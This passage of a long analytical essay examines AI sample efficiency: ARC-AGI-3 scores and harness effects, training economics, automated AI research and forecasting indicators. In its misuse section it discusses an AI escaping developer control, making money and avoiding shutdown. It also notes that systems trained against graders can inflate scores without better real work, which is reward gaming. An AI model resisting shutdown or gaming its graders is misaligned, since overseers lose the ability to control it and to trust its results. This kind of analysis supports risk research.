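| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
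| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so the human-machine ratio, counted in actions, was below 1 on those levels. This must refer to the Provider Adapter runs, because the same performance with the Standard harness would have scored far above 62.7 per cent. The Atari programs that learned from scratch needed two hours of play to reach a typical human score, whereas people finish many ARC-AGI-3 levels in a few dozen actions.

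Smaller and cheaper models have not caught up. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from examples is evidently much easier for such a model than working out which actions would reveal the rule.

### What the harness lets a model remember

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent puzzled OpenAI's engineers, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the foundation's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and any brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

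The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the history could hold only about 42 screens, and a single level can take 50 actions.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and, when the history grew too long, replacing it with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

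ARC Prize now publishes results from two kinds of harness. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model selects, according to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues against the higher number. At Astra's launch, people shared a comparison of 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, but the two models had used different harnesses. With the same harness, they scored 62.7 and 7.8 per cent. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. With reasoning off, the adapter should have little reasoning to preserve, so much of its benefit may come from keeping a better record of the game.

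The Standard harness treats all models alike, which is an advantage when comparing them with each other. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter contains no hints about the games and uses features available to any developer.

The harness can't explain the whole improvement. With its memory preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games. Five weeks later, with similar help, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the harder semi-private games.

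In March the foundation argued that scores achieved with a harness built for these particular games reflect the designers' intelligence as well as the model's. A team at Duke University had built one such harness, which let a model search its record of past moves with code. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it.

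*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Strands Agents, an open-source agent toolkit, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. The comparison is uncertain because the two scores may come from different games. The lower one is the ARC Prize Foundation's official score, but outside developers can normally test only on the public games, which are easier and can be studied in advance. The foundation has itself released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human games.

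### Rules written in shorthand

ARC Prize attributes much of Astra's success to how it kept track of what it had learned. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for recording the state of play. In the game s5i5, for example, it noted the level, the direction of a central hub and the length of each mechanism, then listed which control performed which operation. With rules like these, a model can reason through a plan before taking any actions in the game.

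EMPA also looked for rules and planned with them, but its designers had picked out the objects and invented a notation for it, while Astra had to do both itself.

Earlier attempts at ARC-AGI-3 relied much more on luck. The winning entry in a preview competition in summer 2025 was a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen, then tried as many of them as it could to find a win by chance. It scored 12.58 per cent.

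By the end of 2026, the best competition entries were keeping written rules too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, which it can consult after its prompt fills up. The agent runs on an open Qwen model that isn't trained on the test games, and it scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent on the private games, according to Faisal, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

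Gary Marcus, who had argued in 2018 that deep learning needed supplementing, was delighted by the reports about Astra. He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he calls it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates them.

Marcus has a good case that explicit rules are useful for this kind of learning. It is harder to say whether he was also right that networks need extra symbolic machinery. Astra might have learned to write rules through ordinary training, much as people learn algebra, or OpenAI might have added a component to do it. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works.

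### Vision, cost and changing numbers

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well models do on ARC-AGI-3. People see a coloured picture, while a model usually receives thousands of symbols and has to work out which ones form an object. If this were the main obstacle, low scores would be weak evidence of how efficiently models learn.

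The foundation replies that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game using the Duke harness with the same format. That is persuasive for that game, but the model's zero on the other game could still be due to poor perception. The Strands result is broader evidence, because Opus 5 finished every level without screenshots. Reading the grid as text therefore doesn't prevent a strong model with a good harness from succeeding, although pictures might help a weaker one.

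Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The human testers were paid $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they won, or at most about $21 a game. More reasoning made Astra cheaper because it needed fewer actions and so fewer calls to the model. In the Standard harness, it scored 38.6 per cent for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7 per cent for $26,098 at maximum effort.

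Neither this cost nor the amount of thinking affects the score. Like reinforcement learning researchers, the foundation leaves imagined steps out of its count. Astra may have rehearsed far more actions than people did, although it needed to take fewer.

TNW, drawing on an investigation by Fortune, reports that OpenAI also changed five results in its launch announcement after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, for instance, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2 per cent. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch.

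The ARC-AGI-3 score also rose, from 98.6 per cent in a draft for journalists to 99.99 per cent in the published post. But ARC Prize ran this test itself, and measured 98.6 per cent at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9 per cent two settings lower. OpenAI probably just switched to the better run, which makes little difference to the result.

### What the score leaves out

The action count starts when the game begins, so it excludes the trillions of tokens a model may have read in pretraining and an adult's decades of life, including any time spent playing video games. Chollet's definition requires a test to account for experience, and ARC-AGI-3 does this only indirectly, by keeping its games unlike anything the player is expected to have seen before.

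That protection is weaker for machines than for people. A company could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them, which is what the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. The model would then be familiar with the general style of the hidden games, even though it had never seen the games themselves. Without knowing what OpenAI trained Astra on, we can't tell how much of its efficiency comes from practice with this type of game. If much of it does, the result is still remarkable, but it would resemble the performance of Harlow's monkeys, which solved each new pair of objects in one try after solving many earlier pairs.

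The foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that it lacked the evidence to say Astra had reached human-level general intelligence. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas. Astra's gains elsewhere were uneven. It scored 61 on a broad index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced.

Patel's remark in November 2026 that people master an unfamiliar video game much faster than AI does was already out of date for small, turn-based grid games like these. There is less evidence for richer games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended, but it doesn't say how much play a newcomer would need to do the same.

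Marcus considers robustness the key question. He expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to run into many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. An ARC-AGI-3 player knows for certain when a level is over, while someone editing a magazine or running a business seldom has such a clear signal.

Early experience with Astra's successor fits his prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback he has seen is negative. These are users' impressions, not a controlled test, but they describe the same model that scored 100 per cent on games in which it had to discover the goal itself.

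## Whether dangerous capability requires efficient learning

The third premise is that an AI system can't be dangerous on a large scale until it learns from about as little data as a person does. This is true only if a system that needs far more data can't get it, at least for the skills that matter.

### When slow learning blocks a skill

Slow learning keeps a system from acquiring a skill only if the skill takes more samples than people can collect or generate without spending too much money or time, or causing too much harm through failed attempts.

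Suppose a system needs a million attempts to learn a task, and its developer can run a thousand attempts at once. The table uses invented figures to show what happens if better learning cuts the million attempts to a thousand.

| One attempt | Time and cost of one attempt | A million attempts | A thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a short program that a computer checks | 10 seconds, 0.1 cents | 3 hours, $1,000 | 10 seconds, $1 |
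| Doing a laboratory experiment | 1 week, $500 | 19 years, $500 million | 1 week, $500,000 |
| Running a new company for ten years | 10 years, $10 million | 10,000 years, $10 trillion | 10 years, $10 billion |

Sample efficiency matters most when data are hard, but not impossible, to get. A thousandfold gain saves the program only an afternoon, but it turns the laboratory's hopeless project into a week's work. The company still takes ten years to produce each result, and few investors would pay for a thousand of them.

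Reed (2026) points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even an enormous gain in learning efficiency is useless if the relevant data don't exist. For instance, Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most in its war.

### A cent per use

Copying makes expensive training much easier to afford. As another invented example, suppose a company spends $10 million teaching a model one skill, and its customers use that skill a billion times:

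$10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 uses = $0.01 per use

Running the model costs extra, but the training adds only a cent. People can't spread the cost of their education like this. *The data black hole at the center of AI* imagines someone who must read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to become a competent programmer. That person would reach retirement age early in their training, and even someone who finished it could work on only one project at a time.

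*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a LessWrong essay, argues that companies could automate jobs quickly even if AI remained 100 times less data-efficient than people forever. People would keep the jobs where automation costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than anyone can train a model to do it.

Criminals benefit from copying too. A fraudster who uses a commercial model to write convincing emails pays only to use it, because ordinary customers have already paid for its training. Copying helps much less with a skill that few people want. If the $10 million skill concerns one weapon and is useful only ten times, each use costs a million dollars, which a government could pay but most criminals couldn't.

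### Practice that computers can supply

AlphaStar shows how much practice a computer can supply when the practice is cheap. DeepMind's paper doesn't give a total for the time AlphaStar spent playing StarCraft II against itself, but the LessWrong essay estimates it from details in the paper:

12 training set-ups × 25,000 new steps per second × 0.369 seconds of play per step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years

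Bouchard put AlphaStar's practice at 60,000 years, 2,500 times as long as Bouchard's imaginary professional practised. The lower estimate reduces that to nearly 600 times, which is still far more than a person could do. Despite needing so much practice, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level. The practice fitted into six weeks because the set-ups together generated about 110,000 seconds of play every second.

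This works only if skills learned in simulation carry over to the real task. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap, and *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) uses it to explain why AI has advanced unevenly. Go has almost no gap, because a practice game follows the same rules as a real one. Programming languages also have exact rules. In mathematics, developers can have a model write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

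Patel describes how quickly models then improved at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

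About 10,000 agents worked on that problem. If they all worked throughout, they put in about a hundred years of uninterrupted labour, on top of the trillions of tokens and the huge number of practice problems in their training. No mathematician learns or works like that. (Credit for the method is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.)

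The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Ord's point matters a great deal for the future of mathematics, but it is less reassuring about danger, because someone who wants to misuse a model can supply the question.

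Practice on checkable tasks can also improve a model without making it better at predicting text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Lee lists cybersecurity, programming and mathematics as the areas where models improved most over the past year. Cybersecurity's inclusion makes sense because developers can build many practice systems and can often check automatically whether an attempt to break into one has succeeded.

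AI is already affecting computer security outside the laboratory. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Also in November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

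The first half of that statement counts against the third premise, because it means attackers are getting real help from systems that learn very inefficiently, and didn't need an AI that could invent a new kind of attack. The second half is reassuring for well-run organisations.

### Driving, robots and laboratories

The critics' argument is much stronger when practice has to happen in the real world, and driving is their best example. A teenager learns to drive in 20 to 30 hours, or perhaps 600 to 900 miles at 30 miles an hour. According to the LessWrong essay, by 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers had supervised its software for 10 billion miles. Even Waymo's total is over 200,000 times the teenager's.

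*The data black hole at the center of AI* makes a fairer comparison by also counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday physical experience. Patel still finds a 1,000- to 10,000-fold gap. Tesla's miles fit that range, representing about 3,600 times as many hours as the teenager has been awake, but Waymo's represent only about 70 times as many.

Neither mileage is a count of training samples. The ratio is too high because Waymo's cars drove many of their miles after they could already drive well, and too low because it leaves out the billions of simulated miles Waymo has used to train its software.

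Self-driving cars may need extra miles of training partly because their computers can only hold small models. Small language models need more data to perform as well as large ones, and the same may be true of driving models. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights if each takes up four bits and nothing else needs the space. A leading language model typically runs on a machine with around 1,100 gigabytes. The brain has about 150 trillion connections, nearly 5,000 times the number of weights that would fit on Tesla's computer.

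The essay gives a 60 per cent chance that a far larger program related to EfficientZero V2, the Atari program, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger program would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's computer has. Even if this prediction is right, the program would still need far more driving than the 30 hours in Byrnes's example.

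Still, Waymo's cars do drive themselves. The slow and costly work of collecting data delayed this skill by many years but didn't prevent it. A similar delay to a dangerous skill would be extremely valuable, because it would give governments and companies time to prepare.

Robots have the same difficulty with most manual work. Lee explains that the robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, where it collected years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustments. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because the hammer shifts in the hand, unlike the floor under a robot's feet, and a small error in the simulated friction can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer. Ropes, balloons and half-full wine glasses are even harder to learn to handle in simulation.

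When simulation fails, companies have to pay people to demonstrate the task, or deploy robots that don't work very well and let them improve by trial and error. In November 2026 Lee still doubted that general-purpose robots would be ready for widespread commercial use in the next few years. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026) that he expected AI to be able, by the end of 2027, to make robots do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Even if he is right, folding laundry is a much smaller achievement than solving a Millennium Prize problem.

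Laboratory work is slow for a different reason, which is that cells and patients take time to respond, and faster computers can't change that. When a result comes months later, it may also be hard to tell which of many earlier decisions caused it. AI can still contribute by reading. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to find many connections between scientific specialities whose researchers rarely talk to each other. He isn't sure whether this would lead to cures for most cancers or just speed up the progress science was already making.

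### The outside world as a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that the outside world limits how fast useful AI applications can develop, and give driving as one example. Better self-driving software allowed companies to test their cars in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours, but self-driving took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, which limited how quickly developers could expand testing.

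Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in ordinary offices. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry, or even in each company, and many companies won't want to share their data. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit. For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy.

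They also doubt that a single discovery would remove the problem. They point out that in-context learning is already sample-efficient, but only for some tasks. There may be no one algorithm that learns efficiently on every task.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 discussion, Arvind Narayanan tells Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, what would change his mind. The most convincing evidence, he says, would be a system that had learned a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in a lab. Cotra worried that companies might achieve this through transfer. For example, ten million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the number of real examples needed to train a lawyer from ten million to 10,000.

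Narayanan also agreed that it would be a big shift if, by 2026, a general personal assistant could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. Assistants of this kind are now available, and Meta's chief executive said in October 2026 that over 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with the company's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half. But the number of accounts doesn't show how well the agent does these tasks, so it isn't yet the evidence Narayanan asked for.

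Narayanan and Kapoor's argument explains well why AI has changed mathematics faster than law. It is weaker as an argument about danger, because many of the limits apply only to people who obey the law and care about mistakes. An airline can't use a booking agent that fails one time in ten, but a criminal sending a million fraudulent emails can tolerate a 99 per cent failure rate. Cotra makes a similar objection in their conversation. She is less concerned with when the most cautious hospital will adopt AI than with where the first explosive consequences will occur, and regulation won't delay harmful uses. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

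Narayanan said in advance that if the balance in cybersecurity shifted towards attackers as models improved, he would take it as evidence that some level of capability was too dangerous to develop without preparation. In 2025 he saw no such shift. The attacks of autumn 2026 are a reason to look again, but they don't settle whether the balance has shifted if good security practice still stops nearly all of them.

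Reed extends the argument to superintelligence. He writes that even a data centre full of brilliant automated researchers couldn't simulate the practice it needed, because the outcome of a negotiation or a product launch depends on what particular people want, and nobody knows that until they act. He compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning a strategy that fails within the first five minutes. He also cites a finding that, in one well-known test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that automatic graders accept. A system that trained itself against such graders would keep improving its scores while its real work improved much less.

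I expect this to hold for skills like diplomacy, where feedback comes only from other people, but it is less convincing as a claim about learning in general. GPT-6 Astra had never seen the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, yet it played them more efficiently than most people. So practice inside a company can produce some ability to handle new situations, at least when they are small and have a clear goal.

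### Automating AI research first

Even if AI can't learn diplomacy or surgery without far too much practice, it might still learn to do AI research and then find a way to learn the rest from less data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes this as the AI companies' plan.

Patel, who came around to this view in November 2026, thinks AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value one new concept more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mostly want methods that work, and would gladly pay for a system to try thousands of small changes and keep whichever ones made training cheaper. Models are also very good at connecting existing ideas. Patel adds that the ideas behind the transformer existed before 2017, and that a researcher friend of his thinks someone could have combined them two years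 earlier.

The plan depends on whether a computer can tell good AI research from bad. Patel says in his reply to critics that it often can. Lower loss on text the model hasn't seen directly measures better pretraining. Researchers could also test how fast a system masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

Cindy Wu, one of those critics, objects that finding a measure which can't be gamed is most of the work. Patel answers that a better learning method tends to help everywhere, whatever its inventors were measuring. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

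Sample efficiency seems fairly easy for an automated researcher to test. It could train small models on the same limited text with a thousand different methods and see which model predicted new text best. Learning on the job would be harder to test, because the researcher would need realistic jobs, and Reed doubts that a company could supply them from inside a data centre.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

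METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

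The increase was 1.9-fold on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8), and 1.4-fold when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by then. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

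Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The 80 per cent figure is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli illustrates the idea with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

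software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing for experiments^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast. On this view, automated researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

Other measurements from inside the companies are less dramatic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models can complete in real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

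Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. In reply, Narayanan warned against treating delegated tasks as a sign of an intelligence explosion. Many software companies shipped products only moderately faster once AI began writing nearly all their code, and they still needed engineers. He expects the same in research, with people doing whatever is too hard to specify as a task.

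We can't tell from these figures whether the newer models learn from less data. METR measured how fast capabilities grew, and that growth could have come from more practice problems or better training text. There is decent evidence that inefficient learners can help with AI research, but so far no evidence that they have found a much more efficient way to learn.

### How far automated research might go

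Researchers who accept that AI is speeding up its own development still disagree about where this leads. Erdil told Patel that the evidence didn't justify much confidence in a self-sustaining loop, in which each improved AI uses the same computers and data far more efficiently to build a better one. He put the chance of such a loop in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the loop more likely than not, and expected data inefficiency to "melt away" soon after AI took over AI research.

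Lambert falls somewhere between them. He predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run training on thousands of chips, and he thinks AI could automate much of pretraining research in two to three years. But he means research that improves the current class of models, and he doesn't expect the results to be "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, AI could become much cheaper and better at work that can be checked, while the gap in learning efficiency stays the same.

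OpenAI's chief scientist is more hopeful about new methods. According to Lorica, he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI doing some of the work.

Erdil's and Lambert's doubts are reasonable, but they don't support the third premise as strongly as critics need. A 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years is high for something this dangerous. Automated research could also be dangerous in itself if it moved too fast for people to oversee, even if the resulting models still learned slowly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

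### Misuse and determined opponents

Whether slow learning offers any protection depends a lot on what the AI has to do. Many kinds of misuse need only common skills. Someone who wants to commit fraud or break into poorly protected computers can use what a model learned from ordinary text and code. When something unexpected happens, that person can adapt, so the model doesn't have to learn quickly.

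The same might apply to help with biological weapons, though it is less clear how much the help would matter. In their 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan agreed that the world was badly prepared for pandemics even without AI. Narayanan questioned whether a lack of advice was what stopped attackers. If they mostly lack materials or practical skill, a model that can only advise them adds less danger, and controls on materials would do more good than limits on AI.

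An AI that acted against people on its own would have a harder task. Cotra worries about systems that could survive outside their developers' control, make money and avoid being shut down. People opposing such a system would notice and change their behaviour, perhaps within hours, and data from last month might be useless. AlphaStar learned to beat skilled StarCraft players, but they couldn't change the game's rules or switch off AlphaStar's computers.

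The third premise is most plausible here. A system that needed thousands of examples of each new countermeasure would probably lose to people who needed only one. Current models aren't quite that slow, since they can learn a good deal within a session, but they still have trouble retaining it afterwards. Thousands of copies could also share what they learned, which would help if they all faced the same defence.

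Narayanan raises another difficulty for an AI trying to get rich or powerful. Success in business depends on an edge over competitors, and a system has no obvious edge if everyone else is using a copy of it. This is a good argument when companies sell the same model to everybody, but it is weaker if a developer keeps its best model to itself.

Cotra would prefer AI to keep needing billions of examples for each job. Harmful abilities would then tend to appear first in weak forms, and people would have many chances to build defences before facing the strong ones. She feared in 2025 that companies were instead heading straight for a system that could learn flexibly from very few samples, mostly by practising in simulations and on the companies' own work. The first version the public saw might already do most things well.

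## Which measures of data efficiency would inform forecasts

Cotra feared that a system able to learn from very few samples would arrive before people had prepared for it. A measure of data efficiency that gave early warning of such a system would therefore be very valuable. Forecasters have tried using learning speed in surveys of AI researchers and in Cotra's 2020 report, but the results were disappointing.

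### Milestones that allow little data

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers about when AI would reach 32 milestones. Five of the milestones required an AI to learn from roughly as little data as a person does.

| Milestone | 2016 survey, all answers | 2016 survey, one question | 2022 survey, one question | Status in late 2026 |
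|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2023 | 2021 | 2027 | No clear result |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after 10 minutes | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | Met only for small grid games |
| Recognise an object in real scenes after one labelled picture | 2025 | 2024 | 2027 | Probably close |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | 2024–25 | 2032 | No clear result |
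| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual text, as well as a team of experts | 2033 | 2036 | 2032 | Partly met |

The survey asked some researchers for the year by which a milestone had an even chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen by a given year. Grace and colleagues combined the two sets of answers. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay by Alexander, compares median dates from the 2016 survey and a 2022 repeat. The date it gives for Go from the 2016 survey is almost ten years earlier than the combined date, so none of these dates deserves much trust.

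Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 forecasts and judged all five milestones unmet in February 2023. Translation has come closest since then. Google's Gemini translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same book. Models get nearly all the benefit of that book from its example sentences, so the task is similar to learning from a bilingual text. But a team of experts would be harder to match than one person. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, about 400 times the 50,000 that a top player might play in a lifetime. The usual Atari test is hard to compare with the milestone because it allows two hours instead of 20 minutes and uses a professional's score instead of a novice's.

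These five milestones would have been poor warning signs. Levermore counted ten of the 32 milestones as met by February 2023, when the researchers had expected about nine, but none of these five was among them. AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Someone waiting for an AI to learn Atari in 20 minutes would have had no warning that language models were learning to program.

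Between 2016 and 2022, the expected dates for the Atari and random-game milestones also both moved six years later, exactly as much time as had passed. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. In the summer of 2022, respondents expected five milestones to take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT met them about three months later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites the Atari milestone as one that would imply substantial progress in sample efficiency. It compares 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and reports that researchers now expected 15 of them to be achieved later than they had in 2016.

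More recently, Ege Erdil told Patel in November 2026 that he expected AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, by the end of 2027. Unlike the random-game milestone, this forecast sets no limit on practice, so a system that first played each game for a thousand years would satisfy it. Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040, so he evidently doesn't think that mastering every game would mean full automation was close.

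### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report estimated when AI could transform the economy, based on how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Her reference points, which she called biological anchors, came from estimates about brains and evolution. For one anchor, she assumed that training would take about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, in effect assuming that AI will learn about as efficiently as a child. For another, she assumed that it would take as much as all of evolution.

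Most of her estimates were between these two and had roughly this form:

training computation = operations per second × seconds per sample × number of samples

The operations per second came from estimates of how much the brain computes. The number of samples came from experiments showing how the data needs of neural networks grew with their size. The seconds per sample depended on how long a system must act before its performance can be measured, which might be a second for predicting a word or months for a business decision.

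Suppose a model performs 10^16 operations a second and needs 10^14 samples. If each sample takes one second, training takes 10^30 operations. If each sample takes a day, or about 10^5 seconds, training takes 10^35 operations. Cotra converted such figures into dates by projecting how much companies would spend, how fast computing would get cheaper and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. If these trends together doubled the largest training run a company could afford every year, the extra factor of 100,000 would delay the date by about 17 years. If they increased it tenfold every year, the delay would be five years.

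Cotra's median date was around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, reports that she had underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the retrospective as saying that her forecasts of spending and computing prices were fairly close. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which she had assumed would be something like 30 per cent a year but had been 200 per cent. Over five years, 30 per cent a year gives a gain of 3.7 times, and 200 per cent gives 243 times.

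Cotra's error concerned compute efficiency, so it doesn't show that she underestimated how fast AI would learn to use less data. Much of the progress in compute efficiency may have come from better training text or from smaller models trained on more text. The forecast could therefore have been equally wrong even if data efficiency hadn't improved at all.

She may also have been too pessimistic about long tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take people about three hours. Most of a model's training consists of predicting one token at a time, so skills learned from very short samples evidently carry over to much longer tasks.

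Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, argues that the method works better as a late limit than as a prediction. An estimate that assumes inefficient learning can suggest a date by which computation alone might be enough, but a better learning algorithm could bring success sooner.

### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator would change before the dangerous capability appears, leaving time to prepare. It should also measure learning in the hazardous field itself, or a very similar one, because a model's learning an unfamiliar puzzle quickly may be weak evidence that it could quickly learn to design a weapon.

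To inform forecasts, a measure of data efficiency needs a human baseline, since a sample count alone is hard to interpret. Its results should also mean much the same whether or not the model has seen the test before, and whichever harness the model runs in. The harness can matter a lot, as GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with another on the same games.

Finally, we should be more likely to see the signal if danger is near than if it isn't. Many impressive results fail this test because they would probably happen in either case. Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change a forecast:

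odds after = odds before × (chance of signal if danger is near / chance of signal if it is not)

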